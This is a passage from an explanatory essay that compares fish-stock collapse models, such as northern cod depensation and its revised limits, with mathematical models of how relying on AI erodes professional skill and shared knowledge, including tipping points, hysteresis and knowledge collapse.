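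Where depensation does occur, it can make a large difference. In one fitted model of Bothnian Sea herring, Barrett and Huynh find that, at the same constant rate of fishing, a stock that starts above 94,500 tonnes ends up at 706,000 tonnes, while a smaller one disappears. The rate of fishing that wipes out a stock was often about half what it would be without depensation. The gap is wider in the invented professions, where the rate is 4% with depensation and 10% without it.

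The example is also pessimistic because its depensatory profession cannot renew itself below 200 members, or 20% of its maximum, even when AI causes no exits. In the five fish stocks, the corresponding point was never higher than about 10% of the unfished stock, and some of the fitted models had no such point. A profession like those stocks could shrink much further before it lost the ability to recover by itself. It could still have a critical number while AI was causing exits, because growth per head needs only to fall below h, which can happen while growth is still positive.

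Northern cod provide little support for depensation. When Fisheries and Oceans Canada fitted the same kind of curve to them, it found no clear point below which reproduction suffered. Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, adds that the number of young per spawner did not clearly fall even when the stock was at its lowest on record. The stock had shrunk by more than 90%, but he thinks it probably never became small enough for depensation to appear. He also found no evidence that seals were stopping the adult stock from growing.

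A better-supported explanation for the slow recovery is a lack of food. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and was still at about a tenth of its former level in 2024. In the early 1990s, natural deaths among adult cod peaked at a rate that would leave fewer than one in ten alive after a year. Some of those deaths may have been unreported catches, and scientists haven't fully explained the rest. If food was the main problem, the right model for northern cod is the gradual one with a lower K and slower growth, and the stock may never have been near a critical number.

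### The recovery and the lowered limit

At the start of 2026, northern cod had a spawning stock of 542,000 tonnes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). That is 2.3 times the limit below which the department considers a stock seriously harmed. The department gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone", which begins at twice the limit.

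But the limit has changed. From 2010 it was the average spawning stock of the 1980s. In October 2023 the department's scientists replaced it with 40% of the stock size that would give the largest sustainable catch. Dividing each stock estimate by its reported ratio to the limit shows how much the limit changed.

| Estimate | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Ratio to the limit | Implied limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
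| 2021, old method | 411,000 | 0.52 | about 790,000 |
| 2021, new method | 368,000 | 1.16 | about 317,000 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | about 238,000 |

The same fish were at half the old limit but above the new one. Against the old limit, the 2026 stock would be at about 69% and still in the "critical zone".

The new limit also tends to fall when conditions get worse. Higher natural mortality lowers the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch, and the limit falls with it, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024). The same tonnage of cod then looks healthier relative to the limit, even though more cod are dying. Regular had recommended keeping a limit based on reproduction, partly because it varied much less between versions of the model.

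Supporters of the new limit argue that the old target had become unattainable. Rice told Sustainable Fisheries UW that changes in the ocean had substantially reduced what the stock could produce, even without fishing. On this view, the moratorium worked and the stock has recovered about as far as current ocean conditions allow. The 2026 assessment also shows growth from 284,000 tonnes in 2022 to 542,000, while fishing removes only about 4% of adult fish a year. In June 2026 the government raised the quota by 55%. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) describes the spawning stock as the largest of any cod stock in the world.

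Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) objected that the department had changed what counted as healthy. It saw few signs of growth since 2017, and calculated that the healthy zone now began 270,000 tonnes below the former limit. The growth in the latest assessment partly answers this objection, but its size is uncertain. The stock has grown by 17% since 2022 if measured against the department's 2024 estimate for that year (462,000 tonnes), but by 91% against the revised estimate. After the quota rose, Oceans North (2026) again asked for more caution, while noting at least a 60% chance that the stock would stay in the healthy zone.

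The two sides disagree mainly about what to compare the stock with. Northern cod are far above their 1995 low and well below their 1980s average. They grew again after fishing had nearly stopped, so they cannot have been below the size at which even an unfished stock would shrink under the conditions of those years. The collapse was therefore at least partly reversible, but the partial recovery took more than three decades, longer than a 25-year career. Other stocks have done worse. Cod off southwestern Nova Scotia were at 22% of their limit in 2024, after three decades of measures to reduce fishing, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Status Update to 2023* (2025).

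### From fish to practitioners

| Fishery | Profession |
|---|---|
| Spawning adults (N) | Practitioners who can train successors |
| Young fish that join the stock | Trainees who qualify |
| Largest stock the sea can feed (K) | Posts for people who can work without AI |
| Fishing (h) | Yearly share who leave or lose the skill because of AI |
| Natural deaths | Retirements and ordinary career changes |
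| Stock too small to replace itself (A) | Too few teachers to replace retirements |
| Capelin | Routine work on which juniors learn |
| Catch quota | A fixed number of posts to cut each year |
| Official limit | An official minimum number of practitioners |

A simple comparison of overfishing with layoffs would understate the importance of the capelin row. Closing the cod fishery did not restore the capelin that cod eat. Similarly, a ban on replacing radiologists with AI might not restore radiology if AI still read all the simple scans on which juniors used to learn. AI can raise h, lower K and remove the juniors' practice at once, but the two equations vary only h.

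The row on official limits also suggests that if a professional body set its minimum number of practitioners by how many the market would currently support, the profession could meet that minimum every year while it shrank.

It is unclear whether professions show depensation. When practitioners become scarce, their pay may rise and each trainee may get more attention, which helps a small profession grow. But courses close when too few students enrol, and people avoid careers that seem to be disappearing. The minimum number of practitioners that crafts have needed to survive offers some evidence of which effect is stronger.

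People are in several ways easier to replace than fish. For example, a programmer who has moved into management can retrain and return, which a caught cod can't do. By year 60 of the 5% scenario, the depensatory profession is down to 350 members and would keep shrinking even if h went back to 3%. If 100 former practitioners also returned, the profession would have 450 members and grow on its own, though it would take about 67 years to reach 750. This option doesn't last, because former practitioners age and forget their skills.

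The equations describe a closed population, but experts can migrate. In the same scenario, six qualified arrivals a year from the start would stop the decline at 600. A country can also lose experts to migration, and arrivals will dwindle if every country is losing the same kinds of practitioners to the same technology.

Finally, losing every practitioner is less final for a profession than losing every fish is for a stock, if people can relearn the work from textbooks, recordings and code without a teacher.

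However, the fishery models are too optimistic in one respect, because a fish counts toward the population until it dies, whereas people can lose their unaided skill while still in their jobs.

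## Models in which relying on AI erodes skill, and when they tip

In 2026 several research groups built models that track people's unaided skill instead of the headcount. Most of these models are bistable over some range of conditions, with skilled people working alone in one state and unskilled people relying on AI in the other. The width of that range depends on seemingly minor details, such as whether the modeller averages people's skills.

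### Practice, reliance and imitation

Lambiotte starts with a population in which everyone does the same task, either alone or with AI. Unaided skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, and work done alone is worth s. Work done with AI is worth

b − cx

whatever the user's skill. Here b is the benefit of AI, x is the share of people who use it, and c measures crowding, the value that AI-assisted work loses as more people turn out similar results with the same tools. With b = 1, AI-assisted work is worth as much as a full expert's. The simplest version sets c to zero.

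Skill adapts at a rate λ:

ds/dt = λ(1 − s) while working alone

ds/dt = −λs while relying on AI

Every so often each person reconsiders. They look at one random colleague and, if that colleague works the other way, copy them with probability

1/2 + 0.4 × (colleague's payoff − own payoff)

Suppose people reconsider whether to use AI about once a week, as in Lambiotte's illustration, and λ is 0.2 per week, so skill adapts over about five weeks. An expert who relies on AI for five weeks keeps 37% of their skill, and a beginner who practises for five weeks reaches 63% of full skill. People can see what a colleague earns but not what they would earn after switching. An AI user who copies an expert therefore gets the value of their own faded skill, not the expert's.

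### Why returning is harder than adopting

If one person tries AI in a population of experts who all have skill 1, that person earns b and everyone else earns 1, so AI use spreads only if b is greater than 1. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect whether it spreads, because the first AI user's colleagues are all still full experts.

Now imagine that everyone relies on AI and has lost all skill. Someone who stops using it, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, earns nothing at first. The holdout's skill reaches 0.18 after one week of practice and 0.63 after five, but all the while there are colleagues earning b, and the holdout may go back to AI at any time. Working alone spreads only if each holdout wins over more than one AI user before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when

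average skill of a holdout > b

with the average taken over all the time that holdouts spend working alone. At the turning point a holdout lasts two weeks on average, though some last much longer, and the average skill comes to 0.32. The population therefore returns to working alone only if the benefit of AI falls below 0.32. In simulations with 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, the chance of a return dropped to zero between b = 0.30 and b = 0.34.

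The population is bistable when the benefit b is between 0.32 and 1. If b rises from 0.6 to 1.1, stays there long enough and then falls back to 0.6, people keep relying on AI even though that benefit would have been too low for them to start. Skill erosion alone causes this hysteresis. If skill never faded, people would take up AI and drop it at the same threshold, b = 1.

The relearning rate, which is how quickly unaided skill returns once practice resumes, sets the lower threshold. A holdout starts from zero, so only the speed of the climb matters, and doubling that speed raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting has no effect on it, since in this state everyone has already forgotten everything. When payoffs sway people's choices only weakly, the threshold is

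ρ/(1 + ρ)

where ρ compares how fast skill adapts with how often people switch. In the example ρ is 0.4, which gives 0.29. Stubbornness helps as much as quick relearning here, because people who reconsider less often stay holdouts for longer and regain more skill.

Inside the bistable range, a population tips more easily the faster its members forget. At b = 0.6, a population whose skills have adjusted to its habits slides into full reliance once more than 59% of its members use AI. This threshold falls to 48% if they forget twice as fast and rises to 71% if they forget half as fast.

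### Who still has the skill

Take two professions of 1,000 people each, both with b = 0.6. In each, 700 people use AI, and 600 of the 1,000 are fully skilled while the other 400 have no skill, so average skill is 0.6. The professions differ only in which people are skilled.

| | Skilled among the 300 who work alone | Skilled among the 700 who use AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession A | 270 | 330 | Everyone returns to working alone |
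| Profession B | 120 | 480 | Everyone ends up relying on AI |

The outcomes follow from a dividing line that Lambiotte fitted to thousands of simulated populations. People copy what they see working, and they can see unaided skill at work only in colleagues who don't use AI. Those colleagues earn an average of 0.9 in profession A and 0.4 in profession B, compared with the 0.6 that AI brings. The 480 skilled AI users in profession B help a little, because any who go back to working alone bring their remaining skill with them, but that skill keeps fading as long as they use AI. A unit of skill counts for about three times as much in someone who works alone as in someone who uses AI.

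A professional body that tested all its members without AI and published the average could therefore not tell these two professions apart.

### A few months of cheap AI

To study temporary changes, Lambiotte has people choose a way of working at random in 2% of their decisions. This keeps a few AI users in every expert population and a few people who work without AI in every dependent one, so each state tips into the other more easily. The bistable range shrinks from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

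For a population of experts, the benefit of AI then rises temporarily from 0.6 to 1.2, perhaps because a company sells it at a loss to win customers, before returning to 0.6. If the higher benefit lasts 15 weeks, the population goes back to working alone in all 20 simulations. If it lasts 16 weeks, 30% of the simulated populations stay with AI, and at 17 weeks or more all of them do. The critical duration is a little over three times the five weeks that skills take to adapt.

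The rate of forgetting matters in this case. If skills erode at a quarter of the standard rate, the period has to last about 37 weeks, while at four times the standard rate 11 weeks are enough. Tools that keep their users thinking would slow the erosion and so lengthen the period required, but they would not change the benefit at which a fully dependent population returns.

The lock-in also depends on how far ahead people look. With b at 0.6, a dependent worker who went back to practising would earn less than with AI for the first four or five weeks and more after that, and would be ahead overall after about 11 weeks. If workers planned that far ahead, they would all switch and the lock-in would disappear. But the break-even time is a little over two skill-adaptation times, so it is longer for skills that adapt more slowly. If a skill takes five years to adapt instead of five weeks, the worker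 breaks even after about 11 years, and few people or employers would wait that long. The model's assumption that people are shortsighted imitators is therefore probably unrealistic for someone brushing up their spreadsheet formulas, but more realistic for someone deciding whether to relearn surgery.

### Average skill and individual skill

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) independently built nearly the same model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* and posted it a month earlier. They analyzed it in two ways, and comparing the results shows how much a simplification can exaggerate a tipping point.

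In the simpler version, everyone who works alone has the average skill of the whole population. When half the population uses AI, average skill falls to 0.5, so working alone is worth only 0.5. With mild crowding (c = 0.25), this version has two stable states for any AI benefit between 0.33 and 0.92. A population that tipped at 0.92 would return to its earlier state only if the benefit fell by almost two thirds.

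The fuller version tracks each person. Those who work alone are practising, so they are better than average, and the gap grows with ρ. Their mean skill is

1 − x/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 1 and half the population using AI, this comes to 0.75 instead of 0.5. Because working alone stays attractive even while average skill falls, the range with two stable states shrinks to 0.79–0.96. It disappears when ρ reaches about 2.8.

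That value corresponds to choices that persist for about four times the half-life of an unpractised skill. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) used a review of 53 studies of disuse to fit a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills, so the jump would disappear if people typically kept the same way of working for a little over six months. Many professionals may well do so, but people who decide afresh for every email do not.

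The drawback of persistence is that it divides the population. Two groups of 1,000 people can have the same AI use and the same average skill of 0.6, even if everyone in one group is moderately skilled and the other consists of about 600 experts and 400 people who can do almost nothing alone. Frigerio and colleagues treat this polarisation as a second danger, distinct from lock-in. Yet it may be the better outcome for societal competence, since 600 experts can work to a professional standard and train others, and 1,000 people at 60% of full skill perhaps cannot.

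### When the jump disappears

With the value of an expert's work set at 1, Frigerio and colleagues' condition for smooth change is

(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) ≤ c + 8m

where η is the skill that people keep however long they rely on AI, and m is the rate at which they switch at random. The left side is the strength of the feedback from lost skill to further AI use. The right side adds up what works against a jump. If the condition holds, AI use rises continuously with its benefit, and lowering the benefit again brings people back along the same path.

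In the example, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002, so the right side is 0.266. A population can get below that value if habits persist, as above, or if people retain enough skill. If people's skill never drops below 73% of an expert's, even the simpler version changes smoothly, and with ρ = 1 a floor of 47% is enough. The endoscopists whose unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth would be above both floors if their loss stopped there, but nobody knows whether it did.

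Stronger crowding also removes the jump. Lambiotte's condition for this is that c and the return threshold add up to more than 1, which in the example requires c to be above 0.68. When payoffs matter only weakly and nobody experiments, the two models' conditions are the same. A smooth change can still be fast. With c = 0.8, AI use goes from nobody at b = 1 to everybody at b = 1.12, an increase in b that an ordinary price cut could produce.

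Making AI output more varied can deepen the lock-in, because it weakens crowding, one of the few things that push people back to working alone. When Frigerio and colleagues cut c from 0.25 to 0.10, the benefit at which people adopt AI barely changed (from 0.96 to 0.95), but the benefit at which they return to working alone fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

The condition assumes that each additional user adds the same amount of crowding. If the crowding penalty levels off instead, as one published estimate suggests, a population can drift gradually into partial reliance and then jump to near-total reliance, even where the formula predicts smooth change. The main versions of both models also assume that AI works equally well whatever the user's skill. When Lambiotte lets each unit of skill add 0.4 to the value of AI-assisted work, the width of the bistable range drops from 0.24 to 0.05 in one setting.

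In both models, average skill depends only on how many people use AI. A profession that moves smoothly to full reliance avoids hysteresis, but it ends up with as little unaided skill as one that jumps there.

### The claimed threshold at 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* gives a number for the point at which human capability collapses, and says that AI has already passed it. The model has two equations, for human capability H and for the share of work D that people delegate:

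dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People learn at rate α on the work they keep and forget at rate β on the work they delegate. The small constant ε lets someone with no capability start learning again. Delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds the human's. Social pressure, of strength δ, also increases delegation. Both capabilities are on a scale where 1 is expert level.

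These equations have no threshold at 0.85. Full capability without delegation is stable for every K below 1, which agrees with Lambiotte's adoption threshold. Total delegation without capability is stable at every K, so making the AI worse would never end a fully dependent population's reliance on it.

The figure of 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people with random fluctuations. Average capability ended above 0.80 for K below 0.80, at 0.59 for K = 0.85, at 0.16 for K = 0.90 and at 0.05 for K = 0.95. The researchers took the steepest part of this curve as the critical threshold and attributed it to chance fluctuations that push people over the boundary early. The starting values probably matter too, because the simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their work, so an AI rated at 0.85 outperforms most of them from the first step. In a system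 with two stable states, people who started as full experts might keep their skill even with a better AI.

A steepest point is weak evidence of tipping, because smooth curves have one too. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) locate their critical level of AI dependence in much the same way in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*.

The paper's main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation across 102 scores. Models with a separate baseline for each country fit slightly better but use 16 or 30 parameters, and the three-parameter model scores better on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

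The fit is respectable, but it can't support the threshold. The researchers used only the first equation, with each country's internet use standing in for the share of work that pupils delegate. But a pupil who is online may be watching football or learning algebra from a video rather than delegating work. More importantly, dropping the second equation removes the feedback from lost capability to further delegation. For any fixed D below 1, the first equation has a single stable level of capability, so the part of the model tested against the scores has no tipping point. The average score across OECD countries also fell by 28 points over the period, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, when schools closed for the pandemic. The paper acknowledges that the evidence supports its rates of forgetting but not bistability or a critical threshold.

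To place real systems on the scale, the researchers divided AI scores on four professional benchmarks by human expert scores. The result was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 (0.83 with a lower estimate of its bar exam result), 0.94 for models from 2024, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The scale stops at 1, so it cannot show how far later systems exceed experts. If 0.85 is the right threshold, AI crossed it more than three years ago, and a government that had planned to act at that point would have had to do so before most people had heard the argument.

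The claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker than it looks. The paper estimates that people with no capability would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to get halfway back to expert level, but this assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the very start. In the paper's equation, learning speeds up as capability grows, and solving it with the paper's values gives about 92 steps. At the paper's rate of forgetting, an expert who delegates everything falls to a tenth of their capability in about 77 steps, so recovery is not much slower than loss. In this model, people stay dependent because the AI stays available.

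The simulations of regular practice are more useful. With K at 0.9, requiring people to work without AI one day in five raises their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.31 is still less than a third of expert level. Requiring two days in five raises final capability to 0.53.

### One person and one tool

Two further models contain a single user and no imitation. *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates more whenever the AI does the task better and less whenever it does worse. Each adjustment is sensible in itself, but the learner ends up either fully skilled or fully dependent, depending on which side of a sharp boundary they start. If the AI is halfway to perfect and the learner's skill starts at 0.2, delegating more than 7% of the work at the outset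 leads to dependence. A better AI moves the boundary so that the same start becomes riskier. It also prolongs the early benefits, which hides the problem for longer.

Krakauer's model varies a tool's availability rather than its quality. A well-trained user stays competent until availability reaches about 0.87 of its maximum. Once lost, competence returns only when availability drops below about 0.38. Someone who never learned the skill becomes dependent at any availability above roughly 0.38, so two people with the same calculator can end up in opposite states if only one learned arithmetic first. Prior learning protects users only if they can reconstruct how the tool does its job, as they can with a map but not with satellite navigation. If a skill is hard enough to acquire and maintain, the hysteresis disappears, leaving a single state in which competence is low and declines smoothly as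 the tool becomes more available.

The thresholds in these models look more alike than they are.

| Model | What varies | Independent work collapses above | It returns below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambiotte, without experimentation | Benefit of AI (expert's work = 1) | 1 | 0.32 |
| Frigerio and colleagues, individual skills | Benefit of AI (expert's work = 1) | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| *The enrichment paradox*, equations | AI capability (expert = 1) | 1 | Never |
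| Krakauer, trained user | Availability of the tool (maximum = 1) | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Krakauer's 0.87 is a degree of access and the simulated 0.85 is a level of AI capability, so the similarity between the two numbers is a coincidence. None of the researchers calibrated a threshold to a real profession. The models' results have the same shape partly because the models make similar assumptions, namely that skill fades with reliance and that people rely more on AI when their own skill is worth less.

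### When AI is better than the experts

The bistable range ends at or just below b = 1 in both population models. For tasks on which AI-assisted work is already worth more than an expert's, full reliance is therefore the only stable state, unless crowding is strong enough to keep some people working alone. Even a population of perfect experts who have never used AI becomes fully reliant. These tasks have no tipping point left to avoid, so monitoring how close a profession is to one would be wasted effort.

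A profession can take up AI quickly. Under Lambiotte's equation, with b = 1.2 and weekly decisions, the share using AI grows from 1% to one half in at most 29 weeks.

The benefit b reflects the AI's test performance, its price, the time it saves, who is liable for mistakes and whether clients accept the result, so a system can outscore doctors in an exam while b for their daily work is still below 1. The benefit also varies by task. Frigerio and colleagues cite blind comparisons in which AI did better than people on closed, structured tasks and worse on open-ended ones. A profession may therefore have passed the threshold for some of its tasks and be in the bistable range for others.

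In Lambiotte's model, once the benefit of AI, b, exceeds 1, unaided skill lasts only if people are paid extra to work alone. Topping up the earnings of everyone who does so has the same effect as an equal cut in b. Suppose b is 1.5. A population of experts keeps working unaided if the top-up is just above 0.5, half the value of an expert's output. If everyone has already become dependent on AI, the top-up must exceed 1.18 to bring them back, because the effective benefit has to fall below 0.32. Once they have relearned the work, a top-up just above 0.5 is enough again. Because of this hysteresis, acting late costs more than twice as much per person until the relearning is complete.

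A society could preserve a skill by paying only some of a profession to work without AI. If 100 people in a profession of 1,000 are under contract to do so, they produce 100 units instead of 150, and the profession's total output falls from 1,500 to 1,450, or by about 3%. The models leave this option out because everyone in them is free to copy whoever earns more. Such contracts look affordable even where AI is far better than any expert, if an employer or a government wants the skill for its own sake or as insurance.

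### Relearning without teachers

None of these models sets a minimum number of teachers needed for a skill to recover. In Lambiotte's model and in Frigerio and colleagues', people regain their skill by practising, at the same rate whether 900 experts are left or none. Even when everyone has lost the skill, one person who practises can still return to the full level of 1. *The enrichment paradox* comes closest to including succession, since in some simulations 2% of the population retires at each step and newcomers start with the average capability of the rest. Newcomers therefore start with less capability as the population's declines, which speeds up the decline, but even this model has no minimum number of practitioners for recovery.

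Solitary practice is a fair description of how a programmer relearns after letting an assistant write the code for a year, but not of how a trainee surgeon learns. If relearning slows down as teachers become scarce, the benefit of using AI must fall further before a dependent population returns to doing the work itself. By the approximate formula, cutting the relearning rate to a quarter lowers this threshold from 0.29 to 0.09. If nobody can relearn the work without a teacher and no teacher is left, the threshold falls to zero, and the population stays dependent however expensive or unreliable the AI becomes. The same would hold for a profession that had moved to full reliance smoothly, because people can return along the same path only if they can still learn the work on their own.

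## Models in which shared knowledge stops being renewed

People who relearn a skill on their own rely on knowledge that others have worked out and shared. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to this shared knowledge when AI advice gives people less reason to do the work that renews it. Under some conditions, if the stock of knowledge falls below a critical level, it declines to zero. In a rival model by Enrique Ide, automation also damages learning, but this usually slows growth without a tipping point.

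### Private learning and the public signal

A doctor with a difficult case needs both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of the patient. Working on the case teaches her mainly about the patient, which is what she is rewarded for. It also teaches her a little about medicine in general, which reaches other doctors when she shares it. Acemoglu and colleagues call this by-product a "thin" public signal. Thousands of these contributions together keep medicine up to date, although no doctor gains noticeably from her own.

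When AI gives a doctor good advice about a patient, her own work on the case becomes less valuable, so she does less of it and the public signal shrinks. Better general knowledge has the opposite effect, because a doctor who understands the disease can learn more from a patient's symptoms. In the model, knowledge of the case has no value without general knowledge.

The stock of general knowledge, X, measures precision, so a higher X means smaller errors. From one cohort of people to the next, it changes by

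1/X(next) = 1/(X + new public signal) + drift

Drift stands for changes in the world, such as new diseases and treatments, that make old knowledge less accurate. With a drift of 0.2, X cannot exceed 5, however much people learn.

### Why there can be two stable states

Effort e costs each person e^α/α, and people keep learning until another unit of effort costs as much as it brings in. This gives

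effort = (reward for the last unit of effort)^(1/(α − 1))

If the cost exponent α is close to 1, small changes in the reward cause large changes in effort. At α = 1.1, a 10% drop in the reward cuts effort by about 65%.

In this example with invented numbers, α is 1.1, drift is 0.2, and the new public signal is B × p^10, where p is the chance of getting the general question right. That chance rises with the stock, from 52% at X = 0.5 to 84% at X = 2. Without AI, B is 12. AI advice that cuts the reward for learning by about 3% lowers B to 9, and more accurate advice that cuts the reward by about 7% lowers B to 6. The table shows the next cohort's stock.

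| Stock now | Next, without AI (B = 12) | Next, accurate AI (B = 9) | Next, very accurate AI (B = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2.27 | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 2.88 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 3.49 | 3.29 | 3.04 |

Without AI, the next stock of knowledge is an S-shaped function of the current stock. The curve starts below the diagonal, where the stock shrinks, rises above it at 0.96 and drops back below it at 3.17. A community that starts anywhere above 0.96 ends up at 3.17, and one that starts lower loses all its knowledge. The model is bistable, with 0.96 as the critical level.

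Accurate AI lowers the whole curve. The critical level rises to 1.23 and the high state falls to 2.67, so a community at 1.1 that would have recovered without AI now collapses. As AI improves further, the two levels move closer together until they meet at about 1.85. This tipping point comes when AI has reduced the reward by nearly 5%. With any better AI, the stock falls to zero from every starting level.

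People still benefit from the advice in the meantime. As the AI becomes more accurate, welfare in the high state first rises and then falls, because further improvements in advice help less and the loss of general knowledge does more harm. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related model by Baumann and colleagues, in which AI becomes less useful as more people use it and welfare can fall below its pre-AI level.

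### The condition for collapse

If the cost exponent α is below 1.25, collapse is locally stable, meaning that a stock close to zero falls back to zero. If α is above 1.25, the stock recovers from any positive level.

The cutoff follows from how fast two quantities shrink. When X is small, the chance of getting the general question right is proportional to √X, and so is the reward for learning. The public signal is then proportional to

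X^(1/(2(α − 1)))

The signal needed to keep the stock steady is about drift × X², where X is the stock, so if the stock halves, the signal needed falls to a quarter. At α = 1.1, the signal that people produce is proportional to X⁵, so it falls to 1/32 and the stock keeps shrinking. At α = 1.5, it is proportional to X, so it only halves and the stock grows back. The signal produced and the signal needed fall at the same rate when the exponent is 2, which means α = 1.25.

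Collapse therefore requires an elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), above 4, which means that a 10% drop in the reward for learning must cut effort by more than about a third. This threshold depends on the model's details. The square root, for example, comes from assuming that a guess counts as right if it falls within a fixed distance of the truth. When the public signal depends less closely on private effort, collapse requires a still higher elasticity.

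A profession above the cutoff avoids the trap, but more accurate AI still reduces its stock of shared knowledge. As accuracy grows without limit, both the stock and welfare approach zero. The decline is continuous, and the stock recovers if the AI is withdrawn.

Better sharing of what people learn helps prevent collapse at any α. It raises the high state and, where there is a trap, lowers the critical level and raises the accuracy at which the high state disappears. But in very large communities, each doubling of the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the accuracy they can withstand by only a fixed amount.

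### AI that adds to the stock

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) raise five objections to the model. They think its weakest assumption is that AI only recycles general knowledge. AlphaFold is a counterexample, because it has predicted protein structures that any biologist can use. AI may also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's difficult case into a publishable report.

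Acemoglu and colleagues make that assumption only in their main version. In an extension, AI-generated data adds its own signal each period:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + people's signal + AI's signal) + drift

Zero is then no longer a steady state, because the stock gains something even when nobody makes an effort, but the floor may still be low. In the example with very accurate AI, an AI signal of 0.05 leaves the stock at about 0.5, while a signal of 0.5 keeps it at 2.3, nearly three quarters of its level before AI. People produced a signal of about 5.5 before AI, so AI could prevent most of the loss by supplying less than a tenth as much. More accurate advice still lowers the floor. In another extension, AI improves the pooling of human knowledge, but the stock still goes to zero as accuracy grows unless pooling improves fast enough.

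AI has clearly produced general knowledge in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fawzi and colleagues, in which an AI search found faster ways to multiply matrices. They also cite newer systems that prove theorems using proof assistants, which are programs that check every step. Anyone can use such results, so assuming an AI signal of zero is no longer defensible for mathematics.

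These results are much weaker evidence about medicine or law. AI can create real novelty in formal proof checking because a computer can tell whether the result is correct, whereas testing a new treatment requires patients and takes years. A proved theorem also stays true, so drift is close to zero in mathematics, while medical knowledge goes out of date. The model therefore gives the least reason to expect collapse in mathematics.

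People must also be able to use what AI finds. Anyone can rely on a theorem that a computer has checked, but a proof written for a machine may teach its readers little. Trained people have to simplify and explain the proof before anyone can build on it without AI.

### How sharply people cut back

Kallel and El Louadi also object that collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. They expect it to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning because of licences, liability and reputation, while people who learn only to complete a task may stop quickly. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, agrees in its summary that AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training.

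This objection is sound, so the model is only a warning about what could happen. But a low elasticity would rule out only the trap, since the gradual loss occurs at any α.

The existing data are inconclusive. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may be doing so in private chats. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times, and measuring how much people still contribute publicly and how many stop altogether. But their elasticity measures how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, while the cutoff of 4 refers to the reward for learning. To compare the two, researchers would also have to measure how much AI had reduced that reward.

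They also suggest watching whether AI recommendations get worse as shared knowledge declines, and treat this as the model's most distinctive prediction. Worsening recommendations may be a useful warning sign, but they wouldn't test Acemoglu and colleagues' equations, which hold the accuracy of AI advice fixed even when shared knowledge collapses.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model leaves out older experts who preserve and pass on knowledge for its own sake. AI advice doesn't weaken this motive. Mathematically, these experts have the same effect as the AI's signal in the extension, so even a few of them remove the steady state at zero. This is a good reason to doubt total collapse in any field with committed teachers. But older experts retire and die, and their replacements must come from younger cohorts who may have learned less.

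### Earlier alarms and the proposed remedy

People have often predicted that new tools would ruin the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and Kallel and El Louadi list similar fears about printing, the telephone and the internet. They argue that this record should make us less confident in the latest alarm, but acknowledge that AI differs from these tools because it replaces the reasoning itself.

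The record of past technologies is weaker evidence against this model than it seems. Writing, printing and the internet mainly helped people pool what they knew, and in the model better pooling always raises the stock of shared knowledge. The calculator is a closer precedent for AI because it does a step of the work for the user.

The alarms also tended to be about the mind in general. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish basic abilities such as working memory, which may be fairly resilient, from the specific skills that people hand over. They describe an experiment in which secondary-school students practised mathematics with an AI that would solve the problems for them. These students did better during practice than students who had no AI, but worse on a later test taken without it. Students whose AI tutor gave guidance instead of answers did no worse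 on the test than those who had practised without AI. A society could therefore lose many specific skills while its people remained as intelligent as before.

Another objection is that the model's fixed division of knowledge leaves no room for new competences, such as judging a machine's output. This omission matters for overall welfare, but less for societal competence, because skill in directing AI is of little use when AI is unavailable.

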